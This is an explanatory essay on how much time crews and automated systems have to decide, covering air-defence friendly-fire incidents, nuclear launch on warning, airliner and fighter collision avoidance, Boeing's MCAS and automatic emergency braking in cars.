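An air defence crew may have anywhere from no time to a quarter of an hour to decide whether to fire. Slow drones leave the most time, if radar detects them early. When a missile is two kilometres from a ship, there is no time left to decide, and only an automatic gun can hit it. An opponent can shorten the window by becoming faster, as in a trading race, but air defence has no equivalent of an exchange that can slow both sides down. Crews also have to avoid hitting friendly and civilian aircraft. Over the past four decades they have shot down several, some with weapons that fired automatically and others with weapons that fired only on a person's order.

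### From detection to interception

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. In normal air, which bends the waves slightly downwards, this happens at a distance of about

d = 4.12 · (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. A missile doing 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, arrives 92 seconds later. One doing 900 metres a second takes 31 seconds.

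The decision window is shorter than this, because the interceptor needs time to fly out and the missile keeps coming while it does. If v is the missile's speed, u the interceptor's average speed, r the closest acceptable distance for the interception and s the time that the equipment needs, then

window = (d − r · (1 + v/u)) / v − s

Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. If the radar and launcher need 10 seconds in total to confirm the detection and respond, these round figures leave 73 seconds to decide about the slower missile and 16 seconds for the faster one.

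Most of the fire officers Klein and colleagues interviewed decided in less than 73 seconds, so an alert crew can approve a shot at a single subsonic missile. Sixteen seconds is enough time to press a button if a computer has already identified the target, but not to call another ship and ask whether one of its aircraft is in the area.

The interceptor may also miss. If the crew needs 10 seconds to see the result and launch another, the first must be launched earlier, which cuts the window to 57 seconds for the slower missile and minus 8 seconds for the faster one. Against the faster missile, even a fully automatic ship could not make two attempts in turn and would have to launch both interceptors together.

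Raising the radar adds far more time than speeding up the crew. From an aircraft at 9,000 metres, the horizon for the same missile is 400 kilometres away, a distance the missile takes 22 minutes to cover at 300 metres a second. The ship may still have to wait until the missile is close before it can guide an interceptor, but its captain can use those minutes to identify the missile.

### Guns, ballistic missiles and drones

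Many warships carry a last line of defence for missiles that get past the interceptors. Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun, is effective to roughly 2 kilometres. A missile destroyed within about 500 metres can still hit the ship with debris, so the gun has to destroy it in the 1.5 kilometres before that, which the slower missile covers in 5 seconds and the faster one in 1.7. During that time, the gun's radar tracks both the missile and the gun's own shells and keeps correcting the aim, which no person could do. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch on automatic fire.

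That choice has its own risks. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four shells before anyone could have stopped it.

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts to its target. Ignoring air resistance and the time its motor burns, a missile with range R takes about √(2R/g) to arrive, where g is gravitational acceleration, or about 4 minutes for a range of 300 kilometres. Satellites can detect the heat of the launch, so a battery near the target may get a few minutes' warning, but its own radar has to find the missile before anyone can shoot at it. Suppose the radar finds the missile 100 kilometres away, falling at 1,700 metres a second. If the interceptor averages 1,200 metres a second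 and must hit the missile at least 20 kilometres away, about 30 seconds remain to decide whether to fire.

A propeller-driven Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine, flies at only about 50 metres a second. The table also includes two drones flying 50 metres above open ground towards a radar 20 metres high, with the same interceptor as for the sea-skimming missiles.

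| Threat | Speed (metres a second) | Detected at | Time to arrival | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile, skimming the sea | 900 | 28 km | 31 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | 1,700 | 100 km | 59 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Subsonic missile, skimming the sea | 300 | 28 km | 92 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Jet-powered drone | 150 | 48 km | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
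| Propeller-driven drone | 50 | 48 km | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |

The figures assume flat terrain, a working radar and an operator who notices the track at once. Hills, buildings and the small size of many drones can remove most of the available time, so the last two rows are best cases.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, the US Army's main system against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles, lets its crew choose how much to leave to the computer. In semi-automatic mode, an operator is in the loop and must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop and can only veto shots. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

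John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to engage, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a nuclear war fought above the atmosphere. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are often ambiguous, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does.

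When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but in 1991 they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley accepts that such engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. He criticises the Army for then coming to trust automatic mode in general, while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning where this might lead, but it did not persuade the Army's developers.

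Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft. In the first of these two, the computer misclassified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed, and both airmen died. Britain's Ministry of Defence later reported that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

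Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which added a human approval step without slowing the rest of the process.

Days later, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who oversaw the batteries' engagements, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

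An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, it said, he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was undeserved. His account suggests that more time might not have helped much. The director had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the only step that kept a person in the loop was also a routine part of getting ready.

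The amount of friendly traffic made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, used that figure to explain why even very rare failures could cause friendly-fire losses. If Patriot mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine genuine engagements that Hawley's count implies. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be false, whereas the same computer's alarms would be far more reliable in a sky without friendly aircraft.

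After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot needed permission from an Air Force controller. Getting permission takes time, and a battery may have only 20 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one. He reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

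### People who approved the wrong target

Such losses also happen when a person chooses the target. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards it. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire on it. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying 290 people, all of whom died.

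According to the US Navy's investigation, the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told him it was descending towards the ship. They also linked it to a military transponder code that probably came from another aircraft. The captain was also directing a gun battle and had little opportunity to check. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Three or four minutes were enough to read an altitude from a screen, but nobody corrected the false report before it reached the captain who made the decision.

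The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at American ships for more than a year, and the Gettysburg had been there for only a few days. It fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it exploded. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

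Air Force Times summarises the investigation that the Navy published in December 2025. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. that night. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft had also been faulty for weeks. People on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the display showed the returning jets as unknown, and someone then mistook one for an anti-ship cruise missile.

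The two launches came within about a minute. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. A veto that slow cannot stop a missile that reaches its target in well under a minute.

The faults behind the error had begun much earlier. The Gettysburg and the Truman had been apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea on the deployment, and one officer complained that a two-day joint exercise had left no time to learn from what went wrong. The U.S. Navy lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group, and a failure by the cruiser's crew to challenge the decision forcefully. The investigators concluded that the loss was entirely avoidable. The crew would have had little more than a minute to respond to a cruise missile flying at 300 metres a second,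 but they had had more than two hours after Link 16 came back to establish which aircraft were still in the air.

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

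Press reports soon pointed to a pilot, not to the ground-fired missiles that the phrase "air defences" suggests. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which an American official said that one pilot fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

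If that is right, a person made the choice, and slower steps were available. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot normally checks for a friendly transponder code and, if there is none, flies close enough to identify the aircraft by sight. Even an aircraft without a transponder signal is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es were transmitting the code, or how long the Kuwaiti pilot had, or believed he had, to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still cites only CENTCOM's report of friendly fire and no findings from an inquiry.

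### The drone no radar detected

The Kuwaiti forces were already on edge. The day before, an Iranian drone had hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, south of Kuwait City, and killed six soldiers. The Associated Press obtained the Army's investigation report in December 2026. According to the AP's account in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), neither radar nor any other defence detected the drone, and no alarm sounded.

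Before the drone attack in Kuwait, soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. A loudspeaker gave the all-clear at about 9.38, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof some 20 minutes later. Soldiers told investigators that they had heard a strange sound for about 10 seconds before it hit, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, which carries an ABC News report. They had only those 10 seconds to decide what to do, and they were on foot with nothing to shoot with.

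*Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (News, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically. At 150 metres a second, a drone detected by radar 48 kilometres away would have taken about five minutes to reach the port. In that time an officer could have approved an interception, and the soldiers could have walked back to the bunkers. Faster approval, or no approval requirement, would have made no difference because the drone did not appear on any screen.

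In a similar earlier case, in January 2024, a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*, the first assessment was that the drone had flown too low for radar to detect. The base had electronic jammers but no weapon that could shoot a drone down, so automatic fire could not have protected it either.

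The slow decisions at Port Shuaiba remain in dispute. The Army had moved the soldiers there in the build-up to the war because its planners thought Iran was unlikely to attack a commercial port. Soldiers say they warned commanders that the site lacked protection against drones. The report, much of it blacked out, says the Army made every effort to prevent casualties, and the visible parts do not recommend disciplining anyone. Whoever is right, commanders had the days or weeks it takes to choose where to put a headquarters and which sensors to install.

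### Automatic fire and nominal approval

The main argument for letting a machine fire is the threat of saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more missiles at once than the defenders can handle one by one. If eight supersonic missiles come over a ship's horizon together, a single operator has two seconds for each in the 16-second window. Adding operators helps only up to a point, because they have to agree who approves which target. Hawley criticises Patriot, but says that large ballistic missile attacks clearly require a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust the machine too little may keep it from acting when it should.

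The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Most autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and again before use. Weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them. The directive therefore accepts a human on the loop for these defences, where a human in the loop would be too slow.

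Critics reply that operators often supervise these systems in name only. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogue the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examine four that were involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control has become meaningless in two ways. Operators cannot deliberate because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Each new generation of equipment has also taken over a few more tasks, so what armed forces call human control has gradually come to involve less human judgement.

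An Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after take-off from Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said that the operator had been unable to reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide. Iran's investigators also reported that the crew had failed to realign their radar after moving it, so an airliner leaving the city seemed to be approaching from another direction. Human approval added little protection because the operator had misleading radar information and no time to question it.

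Bode and Watts want international law to set conditions for human control at the moment a weapon is used. Operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, and know enough about the situation around them. They should also be able to question the system's output and abort an attack. Bode and Watts think better training is necessary but will not be enough.

Their evidence shows clearly how human approval fails, but is weaker on how often it does. They chose their four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, and there is no matching record of occasions when an operator rightly held fire. Hawley's experience still supports their general point. He says that developers and users treated the old requirement for "positive human control" as met if anyone at all was at the console. He adds that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic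 in practice, a problem that long, quiet watches make worse.

The disagreement is about when people must exercise control. Under the directive, they can exercise much of it in advance by deciding which kinds of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Bode and Watts regard such limits as important but treat the interaction at the moment of use as decisive. Their conditions are realistic when a drone is five minutes away, but nobody can question the machine's output in any depth when a supersonic missile is 28 kilometres away. A navy that insisted on such questioning would be accepting that some missiles will get through.

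Control in advance depends on its assumptions being right. A ship alone at sea, with no aircraft expected, can safely leave more to the computer than a battery beside a busy air route. Crews therefore need to switch modes as traffic changes, and they must always know which mode they are in. The tactical director in 2003 did not know which mode was active. Patriot's automatic mode was already limited to ballistic missiles when it destroyed the F/A-18, so restricting the type of target does not help if the track is false.

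### A deadline that comes from nuclear policy

Nuclear retaliation has a deadline of minutes even when nobody tries to intercept the incoming missiles. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Russia knows where the American missile silos are, so a president who wants to use the missiles in them has to launch before the Russian warheads arrive. Strategists call this launch on warning, or launch under attack.

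Suppose satellites and radars need 3 minutes to detect and confirm the attack, and officers need 5 more to assess it and reach the president. Crews then need 5 minutes to receive and carry out an order, and the missiles need a margin of 5 to get clear. In a 30-minute flight, that leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. Published estimates tend to be about 10 minutes or less. A submarine closer to the coast might cut the flight time to 15 minutes, in which case the other steps alone would take 3 minutes longer than the flight.

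False warnings have used up some of these minutes. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the American warning system and looked like a massive Soviet attack, until officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had detected sunlight reflected from clouds and classified it as the glow of rocket engines.

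Governments have so far refused to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use them, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control that decision. These commitments do not lengthen the 12 minutes. A president who has just woken up, with advisers reading from a prepared list of options, could be giving the same nominal approval that Bode and Watts describe.

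A missile's flight time is fixed by physics, but it is a deadline for retaliation only if a country chooses to respond before the missile lands. Retaliating does not stop any of the incoming warheads. Supporters of launch on warning argue that an enemy who could destroy the silos without facing retaliation might be more tempted to try, and that an attack might also kill the leaders or cut the communications needed to order a response. The United States, however, keeps part of its nuclear force on submarines that are very hard to find. If it planned to retaliate only with weapons that survive an attack, and protected the means of giving the order, its leaders could take hours or days to establish who had fired and decide what to do.

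## Why do collision-avoidance systems act only in the last seconds?

Most aircraft and cars that seem to be on a collision course never collide, because the pilot or driver turns, brakes or levels off as planned. A system that stepped in a minute ahead would mostly interrupt people who were going to do this anyway. Designers therefore make collision-avoidance systems wait until shortly before it would be too late to respond. For airliners, this is 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet, because a pilot still has to carry out the manoeuvre. For a fighter diving at the ground or a car approaching a stationary one, it is a few seconds at most, and the system acts by itself.

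### Advice to airline pilots

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Their replies contain their altitude, and the delay before a reply arrives gives the distance. A computer then calculates

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

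Two jets 14 kilometres apart and approaching each other at a combined speed of 400 metres a second will close that gap in 35 seconds. A similar calculation for altitude shows whether they will be at the same height by then.

The system responds in two stages. It first issues a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, it issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or change vertical speed. The time thresholds for these advisories are shorter at low altitude, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

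| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 feet | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000–2,350 feet | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

According to slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the system looks for a manoeuvre that will leave a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet. If either climbing or descending would work, it picks the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

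The thresholds have to include the pilot's response time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a collision near Washington, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), quotes an airline manual that gives crews 5 seconds to act on a first advisory and 2.5 seconds on a strengthened or reversed one. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and 3 more to settle into a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft gains about 460 feet. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, it gains only about 335 feet.

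When MIT's Lincoln Laboratory monitored advisories around Boston in the mid-2000s, only about one pilot response in eight was as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. Most of the others were in the right direction but late or too gentle. Nearly a quarter were in the wrong direction, in some cases probably because the pilot could see the other aircraft and avoided it by eye. The wording of advisories also caused errors. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, many European pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so the next version of the system announced "Level off, level off".

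An autopilot that flies the advisory can remove both the delay and the wrong turns. The pilots watch and can disconnect it. Airbus introduced this option on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. On many other airliners, the pilot still flies the manoeuvre by hand.

TCAS II's successor, ACAS X, replaces the fixed thresholds with a table computed in advance. The developers assign a very large penalty to a collision and much smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advice. For each combination of positions and speeds, a computer finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty, allowing for measurement errors and slow pilots. In safety studies that the NTSB cites, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20 per cent and issued 65 per cent fewer alerts. Its standards date from 2018, but no airliner was using it when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. Europe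 had accepted it only in March 2025, and no regulator required airlines to switch.

### Why earlier alerts are often wrong

Suppose an airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute and will level off 1,000 feet below another, which is normal separation. A computer that projects the climb in a straight line does not account for the level-off, so it predicts that the airliner will reach the other's altitude 30 seconds after the pilot plans to stop climbing. With a threshold of 25 seconds, there would be no resolution advisory. With a threshold of 35 seconds, one would sound 5 seconds before the pilot levels off. With a threshold of 60 seconds, it would sound 30 seconds before, and much gentler climbs would also trigger advisories.

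The NTSB confirms that such advisories still occur despite software improvements. International guidance recommends that pilots climb at less than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet when another aircraft is at the next level. At that rate, the projected meeting is at least 40 seconds away, which is longer than the longest threshold.

A needless advisory is a false activation even though a pilot carries it out. It can send an aircraft towards a third one, and crews who receive many needless advisories may respond more slowly to a real one. Waiting also leaves the decision with the pilot while they might still solve the problem, but it reduces the margin. In the example of the 25-second advisory, each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet, and an error in the measured altitude reduces it further.

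### Taking control of a fighter

Most fighter aircraft collisions are with the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The aircraft is working properly, but the pilot is disoriented, is concentrating on a target, or has fainted from the force of a turn. A spoken warning does not help an unconscious pilot, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself.

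The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment. It takes control only when this path is about to touch a safety buffer above the ground. It then performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot.

Three rules govern the design, in order of priority. The first, "do no harm," means the system must not endanger a safe aircraft, for instance by acting on faulty data. The second, "do not impede," means it must not interfere with anything the pilot intends to do, including flying low over mountains. The third is to prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, likewise states that the system should activate only when required to prevent a ground collision.

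A jet diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. Rolling upright takes about a second, or 125 metres, and then pulling up at five times the force of gravity takes about 210 metres more. The recovery must therefore begin at least 2.7 seconds before impact. If alert pilots always begin at least 1.5 seconds before that limit (a figure invented for illustration), a pilot who has not acted 4.2 seconds before impact is probably unable to. A collision-avoidance system can take over between 4.2 and 2.7 seconds before impact without interfering with an alert pilot. If it acts at 3.7 seconds, it has one second, or 125 metres of height, to allow for errors in the map and the measured position.

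If Auto GCAS acted ten seconds ahead, it would interrupt practically every diving attack, and pilots would switch it off. Inagaki's take-off model also gives the computer authority only when too little time remains for the pilot to act, but a pilot near V1 may be alert but uncertain. With Auto GCAS, the lack of any response is strong evidence that the pilot needs help.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. According to Defence Blog, pilots can override Auto GCAS. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes how the system saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in an F-16.

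Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, probably because the page is older. Both organisations helped develop the system, but a recording of a diving jet whose pilot is not touching the controls leaves little doubt that the system saved it. The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such deaths, but a dozen incidents are too few to confirm this.

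### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. They had been approaching each other at 36,000 feet, and both had working TCAS II units.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
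| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Either source of instructions alone would have been enough to keep them apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. Without TCAS on either aircraft, the Tupolev would have descended below a Boeing that stayed level. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions and did not know he was contradicting them.

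The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds to decide whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The rules they had trained under did not clearly give TCAS priority. German investigators named this ambiguity among the causes, and international rules now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise.

TCAS could in principle have reversed its instructions once both aircraft were descending, but version 7.0 sometimes failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Version 7.1 improved the reversal logic, according to an FAA booklet.

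Slower safeguards could also have prevented the collision. The controller was alone, working at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and part of his conflict alert. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes ahead and repeatedly tried to call him, but could not get through.

### No instruction near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 278 feet above sea level. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's TCAS II had issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but it did not issue a resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent.

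The NTSB concludes that the system worked as designed but that its design made it ineffective. The airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew were also turning towards a short runway in the dark, and the alert, "Traffic, traffic", did not indicate where to look. They noticed the helicopter about one second before impact.

Designers originally set the suppression altitude so that aircraft waiting on the ground would not trigger resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so systems can filter out many of these alerts, but nobody changed the altitude limits. Few pilots seem to have known these limits. Investigators asked five pilots from the airline, and only one knew the altitude below which the system stops giving instructions.

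MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower altitude limits, assuming the pilots responded 5 seconds after the first resolution advisory. Allowing TCAS II to issue instructions down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near miss, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, by more than 65 per cent. ACAS Xa with the same lower limit reduced it by more than 90 per cent. With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no instruction to climb. The simulations covered a single encounter, so they do not measure how many needless advisories a lower limit would cause at a busy airport. The NTSB therefore asks the FAA to study the change first and require it only if it proves safe.

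A system can give pilots information earlier than it gives instructions and still leave the decisions to them. A display that receives position broadcasts from other aircraft would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds, each time with the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter crew carried tablets that could have shown an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely looked at them during low flight, and their helmets could not play the alert sound.

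Too many false alarms had already weakened another safeguard, the controllers' own conflict alert. Research cited by the NTSB estimates that 81 to 87 per cent of these alerts are unnecessary. The controller that night responded about 6 seconds after the alert began. He told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

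All of this would have mattered less if the FAA had moved the helicopter route, which it had years to do. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. From 2018 until the accident, helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of airliners about five or six times a month. The NTSB lists the route's placement, and the FAA's failure to review it and act on warnings, as part of the probable cause.

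### A system that kept acting

MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It did not wait until the last moment, and it did not stop when the pilot opposed it. Boeing added it to make the controls feel right near a stall, when the wing loses lift, not because pilots were too slow to act.

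The original version of MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. When a sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots repeatedly trimmed it back up until they lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another sensor failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Each MCAS activation could tilt the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over 9 seconds. The tail would have moved about 1.1 degrees if the pilot intervened after 4 seconds, and the full amount if the pilot took 10. MCAS could activate again 5 seconds after the pilot stopped correcting the tail's position. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots recognising the problem and responding within a few seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken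 more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic.

The real crews also had to deal with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, all caused by the failed sensor. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail within about 40 seconds of MCAS's first activation, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

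MCAS was on-the-loop automation, but pilots had to make a difficult diagnosis before they could veto it. It broke the first two rules of Auto GCAS by harming a safe aircraft based on one sensor and by working against pilots who were clearly flying. The redesigned version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the control column.

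### Automatic braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not. In the earlier example of a child running out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, a system that needs half a second to recognise the child and build up brake pressure stops the car about 9 metres short of the child. The system could delay braking by another two thirds of a second, in case the child turns back, and still stop in time. A driver has no time to spare, and one who must first take back control from an automated car typically needs two seconds or more.

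Waiting becomes harder at higher speeds. To avoid a stationary car by braking alone, the brakes must take hold when the remaining time to collision is

t = v / (2a)

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 7 metres per second squared, t is 1.0 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.0 seconds at 100 km/h. Steering around the car takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed, if the driver has to move 2 metres sideways and accelerates sideways at 5 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h, the last moments for braking and for steering nearly coincide. At 100 km/h, the system has to brake more than a second before an alert driver who intends to change lanes needs to do anything. It can hold off if the driver has begun to steer, but not on the strength of an intention.

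Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevents many crashes. A 2025 study by PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the American government, compared crash records of cars with and without it. Cars with AEB from model years 2015 to 2017 ran into the vehicle ahead 46 per cent less often, and those from model years 2021 to 2023 did so 52 per cent less often. The version that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only about 9 per cent.

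Even rare false activations can outnumber the crashes prevented. American police record roughly one rear-end crash for every 2.5 million kilometres driven. A system that braked hard without cause once every 100,000 kilometres would do so about 25 times for each such crash. Some of those stops would cause a collision from behind. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, describes 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle present, sometimes stopping completely in a traffic lane. Drivers have also complained that the shadow of a bridge triggered braking. In 2024, the American road safety agency NHTSA widened an investigation to about three million Honda cars after similar reports.

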